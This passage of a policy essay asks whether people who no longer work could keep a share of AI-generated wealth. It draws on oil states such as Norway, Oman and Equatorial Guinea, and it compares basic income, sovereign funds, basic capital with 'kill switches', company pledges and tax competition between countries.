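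### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

The evidence that oil harms democracy comes mostly from dictatorships that survived rather than democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

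Norway shared its oil windfall with its people, which is encouraging for established democracies. But it did so while it still needed them, so it doesn't show what happens when citizens stop working. Most of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its offices and its army.

Oil-rich dictatorships have treated their people in very different ways. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, includes Oman among the oil states where most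 citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generous public services to its rulers' fear of an organized movement that wanted to replace the government in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers used the services to reduce the movement's support, and oil revenue let them pay for soldiers and schools at the same time. Separatists and rivals within the elite don't lead rulers to spend this way, because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own state, and elite rivals are cheaper to buy off directly.

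They then tested the idea across many countries. In oil states that faced an organized threat to the central government, secondary school enrollment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one. The results for primary schools were mixed.

So the power to disrupt has sometimes replaced the power to withhold work. Small payments may not be enough to prevent disruption. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. It also finds that payments directly to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments.

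Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, because such a ruler could detect nearly every threat and defeat an uprising with cheap drones. They also think a ruler who made concessions under pressure could withdraw them later. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that concessions would last, because cutting an established welfare program gives the opposition something to rally around. That protection would also weaken if the opposition could no longer organize.

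### Would ownership, votes or cheap goods be enough?

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider it too fatalistic to assume that people who don't work will lose everything. Every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labor isn't considered very valuable, including the old and the disabled. Taxpayers maintain this support by backing a legal system that punishes anyone who stops paying, so retaliation can sustain generosity as well as collusion.

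Pensioners are a favorable case, though, because they vote in large numbers and have working relatives. The workers who pay for pensions also expect to need one when they are old, while the owners of AI companies may not expect ever to need a basic income.

Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produced their income. The table follows their order.

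| Proposal | What citizens would receive | What they could do if someone tried to take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Vote for a different government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on capital that the state owns | Vote for a government that uses its power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Vote as shareholders, and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad |
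| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can shut down some of the machines | Switch off the machines |

Another proposal, universal basic services, would provide necessities such as food and housing for free. The kill switches are partly a thought experiment, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that they could be very dangerous. But unlike any cash payment, the switches would give people something like the power to strike.

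Ownership may be worth little without other kinds of power. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast compared the human owners of a machine economy to a figurehead king who still owns everything on paper. Such owners would produce nothing and decide nothing, so others might stop respecting their property rights.

The same guest also noted that keeping people alive might be very cheap. Suppose a decent life costs $20,000 a year today, and AI cuts that by 95 percent, to $1,000. If a citizen's support were worth only $2,000 a year to rivals, competition could push their offers up to twice the cost of a decent life. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today, so even slightly generous owners could support everyone.

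Some things may not get cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose $5,000 of the $20,000 goes on housing and energy. If those prices doubled while everything else became free, a decent life would cost $10,000, five times what the rivals would offer. Charity might cover the difference, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A quarrel or a new bargain among the owners could end that charity.

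### What the rivals have offered so far

AI companies compete hardest on access to their products, through free services and price cuts. But free AI doesn't cover food and rent for a person who loses their job.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed several ways to support workers, including wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he thought long-term income support would probably be necessary. Governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains taxes, or give everyone a capital account. Elon Musk of SpaceX has also endorsed a basic income.

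These statements are not bids like those in the opening example, because a tax on the whole industry would also cost Anthropic's rivals money, and citizens would receive the same payment whichever company's model they used. Neither company would win customers by supporting the tax, though either might win some goodwill. Anthropic has come closer to a bid by pledging to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause. Rivals would be outbidding one another if, say, one promised the public a fixed share of its profits and another promised a larger share.

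OpenAI once made a similar promise by capping investors' profits, but it removed the cap in 2025. Its foundation still owns about a quarter of the company, though the public has no vote on how the foundation spends its money.

*Position* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The argument for acting early is strong if votes and protests are losing their force, because it is harder to take away a fund or shares that people already own than to break a promise. But Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind states that didn't.

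Suppose two countries each host AI companies with $100 billion in taxable profits, and each taxes them at 30 percent, raising $30 billion. If one country cut its rate to 20 percent and attracted all the companies, it would raise $40 billion and the other would raise nothing. If the other country matched the cut, each would keep its companies and raise $20 billion. Both could keep their rates at 30 percent if each expected the other to retaliate against a cut. Citizens who live on those taxes would benefit from this tacit collusion if their governments passed the money on.
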